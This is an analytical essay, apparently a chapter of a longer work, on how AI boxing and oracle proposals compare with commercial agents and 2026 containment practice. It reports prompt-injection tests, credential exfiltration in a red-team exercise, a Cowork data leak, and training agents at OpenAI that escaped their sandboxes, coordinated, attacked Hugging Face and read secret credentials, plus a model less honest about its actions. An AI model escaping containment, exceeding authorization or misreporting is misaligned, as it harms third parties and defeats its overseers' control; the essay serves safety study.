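In March 2023 OpenAI began using plugins to connect ChatGPT to other companies' software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in it. Plugins supplied that process. The first came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable, and OpenAI expected people to use them for tasks like booking flights and ordering food.

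OpenAI said it added plugins because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch, outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, and the model needed information that was too recent or too personal to be in its training data.

OpenAI restricted its own two plugins more tightly. One was a web browser that could request pages but not submit forms. This reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, because the address of a requested page can carry information out. The other ran Python code in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that the sandbox would be more useful with a connection, but called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff". These limits applied only to OpenAI's own tools, so the model could still place an order through a shop's plugin.

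Before the launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and admitting users gradually from a waitlist.

Each plugin still needed somebody to build a connection to one service. In October 2024 Anthropic removed that requirement by letting its model Claude use ordinary programs through the screen. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot, calculates how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicks or types. Anthropic's commercial reason was that a vast amount of modern work happens on computers. Claude was still unreliable at using them. During one demonstration it stopped coding to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park, and it completed 14.9% of the tasks on a standard test where people generally manage 70–75%.

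Anthropic released computer use early partly for safety. It judged that the model did not yet need stronger safeguards, and that it was better to find the problems in this model than to introduce the ability later in a much more dangerous one.

Advocates of boxing would have withheld access until they had grounds for trusting the system. Anthropic granted access while the system was too weak to do great harm, hoping to learn from the experience. That approach can reveal faults that nobody would find while the system was confined, but it works as a precaution only if the developer is prepared to withdraw access when later models become dangerous. Anthropic's announcement set no conditions for doing so.

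### Agents for paying customers

In January 2025, OpenAI released its own computer-using agent, Operator, which could order groceries, book a table or buy tickets in a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, describes a future ChatGPT that can take actions for its users as well as answer their questions. OpenAI said publicly that Operator would save people time and open "new engagement opportunities for businesses" (quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI unveils Operator*).

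OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, and it made 13 harmful mistakes. A user could easily reverse eight of them, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The main safeguard was to make Operator ask for confirmation before doing anything that affected the outside world, such as sending an email. OpenAI estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On certain sites, including email services, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It was supposed to refuse some tasks altogether, such as bank transactions.

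This resembles the compromise in which the drug company's chemist approves only the steps that are hard to undo. But Operator itself had to recognize those steps. In a test on 607 tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, which left the user no chance to refuse in the other 8%.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a tool that wrote long reports from web sources. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator had been poor at detailed analysis, while deep research couldn't interact with websites or reach pages behind a login. The new agent had its own virtual computer, two browsers and a terminal for running commands with limited network access. Users could also connect it to their email and other accounts.

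The extra tools probably helped the agent answer questions too. On a test of finding obscure information online, it scored 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research. The underlying model had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

OpenAI wrote that the agent's wider range of tools and larger audience raised its "overall risk profile", even with the new safeguards. As a precaution, it also treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still released the agent to paying subscribers, with additional safeguards. It also planned to keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. Gwern had predicted this pressure against human approval.

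By 2026, agents had become an important business. OpenAI reported record use of its GPT-5.4 model for agent work and more than 2 million weekly users of Codex, its coding agent. Business customers brought in over 40% of its revenue.

### How many people use them

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI. Later that year, CTV News reported OpenAI's claim that its models reached more than a billion active users and two million businesses.

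Agents are less common than chatbots but are spreading quickly in large companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) compares 595 respondents from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue with 1,035 from smaller ones, and finds that the larger companies are moving much faster from experimenting with agents to scaling them up. ITPro gives McKinsey's figures for companies of all sizes as about 20% for agents and 47% for chatbots.

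Use also varies within companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT departments but only 3% in manufacturing. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. It measures what people say about their employers, not how much work the agents do.

So agents have not replaced systems that mainly answer questions, and by this measure chatbots are still more than twice as widespread as agents. But a chatbot that can search the web or run code is no longer an oracle in the strict sense, and few users would notice the change.

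### What happened to the advocates' assumptions

One proposed limit was to allow only a few, carefully trained users. Roughly one in nine people alive now use ChatGPT each week, and none of them needs training. Confirmation requests give each agent user a small part of the gatekeeper's job, because the user can refuse a purchase or an email. But the user usually has no colleague to consult and wants the task finished.

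With so many users, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Operator made five of the more serious mistakes in 100 tasks, which is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the rate were 5% and confirmations prevented nine in ten of these mistakes, about 5,000 would still occur in a million tasks.

The assumption partly held at the start of each release. OpenAI admitted plugin users from a waitlist, and it gave Operator first to vetted outside testers and then to a limited group of customers. It also blocked all customers from using Operator for some of the riskiest tasks, including trading stocks.

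An oracle confined to one narrow channel can name a molecule, but somebody else has to order it. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, Operator logged in to a DNA supplier's website and reached the page for uploading an order in all ten attempts. It was poor at the biology and struggled to read long DNA sequences from the screen, but these were limits on its ability, and no barrier separated it from the supplier.

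The new channels also let outsiders send the AI instructions. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides commands in a web page or email, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. If the drug company's agent visited a supplier's website, hidden text there might contain a command to send the company's list of unpublished molecules to a stranger.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Safeguards within the model reduced the success rate from 62% to 23%. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

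Writers on boxing mostly feared that the AI would manipulate its keepers. Prompt injection brings back a version of Lampson's older problem, in which a program leaks a customer's confidential data to someone else. The attacker no longer has to own the program, as in Lampson's version, and only has to write something that the program will read.

Developers still train and test their systems in restricted settings before release. Anthropic kept Claude off the internet while training it to use a computer, and Operator's testers built mock websites and email accounts to avoid causing real harm. OpenAI admitted that these precautions might make the tests miss the worst real-world risks. It therefore treated the limited release as a further test, watching how customers used Operator before offering it more widely.

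The advocates had imagined that testing would be complete before anyone decided to release a system, but in practice developers expanded access while testing continued. Some test results could still prevent a release. Under the rule OpenAI applied to Operator, it could deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. OpenAI rated Operator low in three categories and medium in persuasion, the ability that matters most to a gatekeeper.

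The assumption that the system would know little about people failed first, because GPT-3 had learned from human writing before anyone connected it to a browser. Nakano and colleagues then trained WebGPT mostly on questions from Reddit. They trained the model that scored its answers on about 16,000 human judgments of which of two answers was better. They warned that this encouraged WebGPT to choose references that the judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly. Armstrong had raised a similar concern about human feedback in 2012.

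Connected accounts now also give language models private information about individual users. Developers do withhold some information that the systems can work without. For example, when a user takes over ChatGPT agent's browser to log in, OpenAI does not collect the password, because the model doesn't need it and "it's safer if it never sees it".

WebGPT also started each step with no memory except its written summary, and this limit resembles the proposal to reset an oracle. By contrast, ChatGPT agent's virtual computer keeps the context of a task, and its browser can stay logged in to websites between visits.

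Armstrong wanted people to check about a thousand answers by hand and find no errors. OpenAI released Operator knowing from its tests some of the ways it could fail, and relied on safeguards to make those failures rarer and less harmful. Armstrong's standard would be unreasonable for a wrong food order, which is not a catastrophe. But the decision had changed from how to rule out even one disastrous answer to which failures customers could tolerate.

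The developers did accept some delay by limiting early access and making agents wait for the user at important steps. None of the release documents describes anything close to Yampolskiy's panel of experts reviewing each question.

### Refuted or overtaken?

Armstrong and Babcock had argued that certain precautions would reduce the danger if developers kept a powerful system isolated. None of these products was a boxed oracle, so their releases provide little evidence about whether the precautions would have worked.

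The developers also had good reason to ignore some of the precautions at first. Heavy containment was meant for a superintelligence, and WebGPT could barely use a search engine. But the models improved while their access grew. The burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues described rose somewhat, since OpenAI's later safety reports include measured error rates, outside testing and tests for dangerous abilities. But nobody had settled in advance how much proof would be enough, so developers had no definite point at which they would have to stop.

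Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default proved less accurate. ChatGPT fitted it reasonably well in 2022, when users read the model's suggestions and carried them out themselves. By 2025 OpenAI was offering to carry out such suggestions for its subscribers. But Karnofsky had also said that people might automate more once a program had proved reliable, and OpenAI's gradual reduction of oversight in its commercial products follows that approach.

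Developers did not adopt the counterfactual oracle for a different reason. It earns reward only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them, whereas WebGPT's human feedback came from people who had read its answers and said which they preferred. That feedback was easy to collect and improved what users cared about. A company that switched to rewarding only erased answers would have given up that feedback to prevent a kind of manipulation that its models were not yet known to attempt.

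### Did interest fall because the designs solved too little?

Researchers may have lost interest in the old designs because commercial agents made them seem irrelevant, or because the designs didn't solve enough of the problem. LessWrong lists forum posts on oracles and on boxing, and their dates offer a rough way to compare the two explanations.

| Year | Posts listed under oracles | Posts listed under boxing |
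|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 5 |
| 2019 | 11 | 8 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 6 | 13 |
| 2024 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 7 | 6 |

Some posts appear on both lists, so the columns can't be added together. More than half of the oracle posts from 2018 are about mathematical devices that share little with oracle AI except the name. The lists also include only posts that somebody labeled, and they don't show what share of the forum's writing these topics made up.

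The fall in oracle posts after 2019 came too early for agents to have caused it. The number had already dropped from 11 a year to 2 when Nakano and colleagues published *WebGPT* in December 2021. Much of the drop occurred because Armstrong moved on to other subjects. He wrote seven of the 11 posts in 2019, including two about his contest, and his last post on either list announced the winners in June 2020.

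The contest's results give the rival explanation some support, since even the winning question for a counterfactual oracle still required a company to do some of the work itself. Nobody had shown that training would produce a system that pursued the specified reward. A researcher could reasonably have decided that the design wasn't useful enough to justify the effort.

However, people had known about serious weaknesses for years without giving up. A taxonomy of oracles posted on the forum in 2012 and summarized by LessWrong already included the objection that anyone able to give an oracle safe goals wouldn't need the oracle. Armstrong found the search for controls discouraging in 2012, yet he kept publishing new designs until 2019.

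Interest in oracles also returned in 2022, though the subject had largely changed. Judging by their titles, at least three of that year's nine oracle posts are about generative or language models, including *Training goals for large language models* by Johannes Treutlein. He also helped to prove the results on self-confirming forecasts, and he worked with Hubinger and others on using language models as predictors. He evidently kept working on the problem after finding flaws in the older designs. Bengio later took up the problem with a new training method. Yampolskiy, by contrast, went from designing protocols to arguing that full control is impossible.

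Boxing posts also peaked in 2022, and most of that year's posts appeared before ChatGPT launched at the end of November. This also counts against the idea that Yudkowsky's games had ended the discussion long before. In 2023, at least four of the 13 posts were about real products, such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The number of posts then fell each year as agents spread. Agents may have made the older proposals seem out of date, or people may have continued the work under other names, such as AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned.

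The two explanations therefore seem to fit different periods. The counterfactual oracle lost its main advocate before commercial agents existed, and its limited usefulness may have contributed. Boxing attracted new interest just before agents arrived, and then the discussion moved toward systems that people were already using. One of the most popular posts on LessWrong's boxing list, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris in 2024, has the title *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*

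## Does technical isolation hold, and what is it used for now?

An agent with no access to files, software or websites would be of little use to customers, so companies that sell agents use isolation to limit what the agents can reach, and combine it with training and monitoring. In 2026, agents got past these limits at both OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether technical barriers can contain a capable AI.

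### Limiting the damage

The fullest account of this approach is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026. It separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do, which Anthropic calls the "blast radius". Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows whenever an agent gains a new ability or more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it wouldn't have considered a year earlier.

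Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug company's agent makes one destructive mistake in 1,000 tasks and can reach the files of one experiment. Its successor makes one in 10,000 tasks but can reach the files of all 500 experiments. If each mistake destroys everything within reach, the company loses an average of one experiment per 1,000 tasks with the old agent and 50 with the new one. Restricting the new agent to one experiment at a time would cut the average loss to one experiment per 10,000 tasks.

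One way to limit the damage is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, originally asked for permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. In a newer mode, an AI classifier approves the safer commands, but it lets through about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

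The other way is to restrict what the agent can reach. Training makes a model less likely to obey hidden instructions in a document, but can't guarantee that it will refuse them. In one test, a single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. A boundary doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If the drug company's passwords never enter the sandbox, a careless chemist, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker can't leak or steal them from it.

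Anthropic adapted the boundary to what each product's users could supervise:

- On claude.ai, the model runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary container that has no access to the user's own files.
- Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer. Its sandbox lets it read files, write within the project folder and, by default, use no network. This cut permission requests by 84%.
- Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a computer command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders they select and a list of approved network destinations.

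Armstrong's box still needed a gatekeeper to read the AI's messages. Anthropic designed its sandboxes partly so that users could watch the AI less closely, which makes a faulty sandbox more dangerous.

Anthropic also gave up some isolation to make Cowork more reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. Yampolskiy had wanted a similar arrangement, with supervision by programs that had no option to release the AI. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach.

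### Isolation alongside alignment and monitoring

OpenAI's developers face a similar problem before a model has any customers, because they let it run code and use tools during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to be as rigorous as those engineers, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

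The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the three kinds of safeguard in the guidelines:

- Alignment training tries to prevent bad behavior, for example by not rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks.
- Containment limits what the model can reach if it misbehaves anyway. Developers are supposed to attack their own sandboxes repeatedly and repair the gaps they find.
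- Monitoring looks for misbehavior during the run, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the report, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure they would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

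Alfonseca and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply to a safety case, because a safety case concerns one training run rather than every possible program. A safety case also doesn't provide certainty, so the developers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The balance between the layers changes as a model moves toward release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxing and other security measures during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Once people use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so its alignment and the controls built into the product matter more.

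The reasoning about the research stage is close to the premise of AI control. Researchers in that field assume that a model may be misaligned and working against its developers. They look for ways to get useful work from it safely without first establishing its goals.

One layer of protection can also interfere with another. Some of Anthropic's business customers complained that the virtual machine confining Claude in Cowork also prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but it admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

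### The breach at Hugging Face

The most serious failure of 2026 began in the systems where OpenAI trains and tests its models. OpenAI had allowed the agents there one restricted connection to the outside. The agents used it to reach the open internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The following dates come from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) by Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, and from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

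- Around April: agents begin looking for a way onto the open internet.
- Late May: they find one. An OpenAI team sees an agent posting to a message board that the agents have set up, and takes no action.
- July 4–5: the agents send so much traffic that they crash the service they are using. OpenAI rebuilds it but leaves a flaw that has been publicly known for weeks.
- July 11–13: agents break into Hugging Face.
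- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- July 19: agents have administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster and are reading secret credentials.
- July 20: OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried out the attack, and moves to contain them.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. They also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their own test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

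Green writes that the agents thought the test answers might be on Hugging Face, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Neither motive requires a goal beyond the test. The episode resembles the worst case that the counterfactual oracle was designed for, in which a system escapes because that could raise its score.

OpenAI had the first warning about six weeks before the attack. Its monitoring covered the uses it considered riskiest, including its main reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run or other use in which a model had tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards:

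- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- It strengthened the sandboxes and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also designed the network so that one compromised part would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the capability of its model Sol.
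- It set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. After the breach, OpenAI accepted this extra computing and a delay to its research. Babcock and colleagues had expected developers in a race to refuse such burdens.

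OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring system running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it built the system, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

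### A second gap at OpenAI

On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake and got limited internet access, which it used to query an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, says OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

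The barrier failed again, but this time another layer caught the failure quickly. This is only one incident, reported by OpenAI, but it supports using several layers better than the replay does.

OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for current systems, provided somebody gives the order in time. A confined AI running at the speed Vinge imagined could do more than a year of thinking in those 35 seconds.

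### Anthropic's incidents and the Google case

Anthropic found that two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during its tests of hacking ability, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. One of the models published software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside evaluations of hacking ability and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

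Two earlier incidents involved Anthropic's products. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so Claude had no obvious reason to find it suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this.

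In the other incident, someone outside Anthropic reported that an attacker could get a user's files out of Cowork through Anthropic's own online service, which the network filter had to allow because Cowork can't work without it. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company changed the filter to accept only requests tied to the user's own session.

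In Lampson's terms, the Cowork leak used a legitimate channel. Anthropic concluded that an attacker could use any destination on the approved list in the same way. Approving a website for one purpose may allow several others, because each entry on the list lets the agent do everything it can do at that destination.

Green also mentions that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into doing some mild damage to websites. If Google prompted the model to attack, the case is evidence about Gemini's hacking ability rather than about whether a barrier can contain it.

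### Defeated and misconfigured barriers

The old dispute was about whether a box could hold a system more intelligent than the people confining it. Cases where an agent defeated a barrier are different evidence on that question from cases where people set the barrier up wrongly.

At Hugging Face, the agents defeated working defenses by using previously unknown software flaws. This supports the skeptics and Babcock and colleagues, who inferred in 2016 that the common isolation products contained many undiscovered flaws. The agents were far from superintelligent, and a stronger system would presumably find more flaws. But they started with a connection that OpenAI had provided to make them useful, so their success doesn't show that they could have escaped a sealed machine with no connection.

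Anthropic's three breaches and OpenAI's September incident began with configuration mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether a correctly built barrier would have held. They show how often people fail to build one, even at companies with strong security teams and good reason to be careful. If a laboratory runs 200 separate environments and has an independent 1% chance of misconfiguring each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one has a gap, which a persistent agent may well find.

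In the Cowork leak, the filter worked as its designers intended, so neither kind of failure occurred. The designers had approved a destination without considering everything an agent could do there. Better software alone wouldn't have prevented the leak, because someone has to decide what the agent needs to reach and work out what else that access allows.

### Is sandboxing enough?

In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green points out that OpenAI's agents, which shared a service, could leave instructions for one another even though they were in separate sandboxes. Those instructions changed what the recipients did.

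Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A worm among AI agents would need a message that takes over one agent and a way for that agent to carry the message to another. Personal assistants that exchange email or edit shared documents would meet both conditions, even if each ran in its own sandbox. Green adds that OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet seen such an attack outside tests.

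If Green is right, a company could isolate every agent correctly and still have an insecure system. The drug company might run its chemistry agent and its purchasing agent on separate virtual machines, but the purchasing agent still has to read the chemistry agent's orders. An order could contain a harmful instruction, which would reach the purchasing agent without breaking either machine's isolation.

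TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* attributes the July breach to an ordinary engineering failure. It was written by the chief executive of Coder, which sells software for running development environments and so has a commercial interest in the question. The article accepts that frontier models can be dangerous hackers, but argues that poorly built sandboxes are easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome.

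The article recommends a published scale for comparing sandboxes, which rates the strength of seven layers, including files, network access and passwords, from 0 to 4. A rule that the agent can ignore scores 1. A rule scores 2 if software enforces it and the agent can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change it. A restriction scores 3 if the operating system's core enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. Such a scale would help customers, who otherwise have little way to tell a strong sandbox from a weak one.

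Much of Green's own account supports this reply. OpenAI's staff ignored an early warning and did not fix a known flaw. A more careful team might have stopped the agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

But careful configuration may not be enough against the strongest models. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of a test in which the security firm Trail of Bits had GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, try to break out of a virtual machine. The tester had expected it to succeed but was still struck by how often it did and by the methods it used. The conclusion was that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even harmless features, such as support for a display, give an attacker more to exploit.

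OpenAI had similar results after it rebuilt its systems. It moved frontier model training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The findings, published in October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Because the models found these gaps in a test, OpenAI could work on them before an agent exploited them outside one. But the findings also suggest that carelessness alone did not cause the July failure.

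In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation tools held but the company's own additions failed, so it advises developers to rely on software that has survived years of attack. Its results may differ from those of Trail of Bits and OpenAI because they directed capable models to break out, while Anthropic was describing products in everyday use and the attacks people had reported on them. A virtual machine that is adequate for an office assistant may be much too weak for testing a model's hacking ability.

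The engineering reply therefore explains much of what went wrong in 2026, but it is a poor reason to expect that isolation will be enough from now on. Developers can repair each flaw they find, but each new model may find others. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

### What survives of the old proposals

Agent products now routinely include several precautions proposed for oracles, usually in a weaker form. Network restrictions have changed the least. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the coding agent's default settings block network access and let it write only in the project folder. Users can loosen these limits, and the agent can still read many files elsewhere on the computer because programming tools need them. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could do harm within these limits.

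None of the companies limits the answers people see to "yes" or "no". The closest current equivalent of the low-bandwidth oracle limits what one AI agent passes to another. One agent can read an untrusted web page and send only structured facts to the main agent, which leaves less room for hidden instructions than the full text would. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the page.

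Armstrong wanted to ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers. Developers now more often have one model check another's actions, and LawZero intends its predictor for a similar purpose. Both methods are much less useful if the systems can coordinate, as the agents in OpenAI's supposedly separate sandboxes did.

Staged release has become more formal since Operator. OpenAI requires a safety review before a research model is released to employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that reached limited internal use. The company withdrew access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then added tests and monitoring and restored some access. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its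 predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized.

| Old idea | Present form | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted network access | Offline training at OpenAI; Codex blocks the network by default; Cowork reaches only approved destinations | Many tasks need a connection, and each one may allow more than its designers intended |
| Limited outputs | Agents that pass on structured facts; file access that allows reading but not writing or deleting | People still read and act on unrestricted text |
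| Resets | claude.ai starts each session with a fresh set of files | Anthropic reports that more of what agents work from now persists between sessions, including any harmful instructions |
| Several systems compared | Models that approve commands, monitor other models or attack sandboxes | The checker may miss things, and agents may find ways to communicate |
| Staged release | Reviews before internal use and before public release | Some faults appear only after access has widened |
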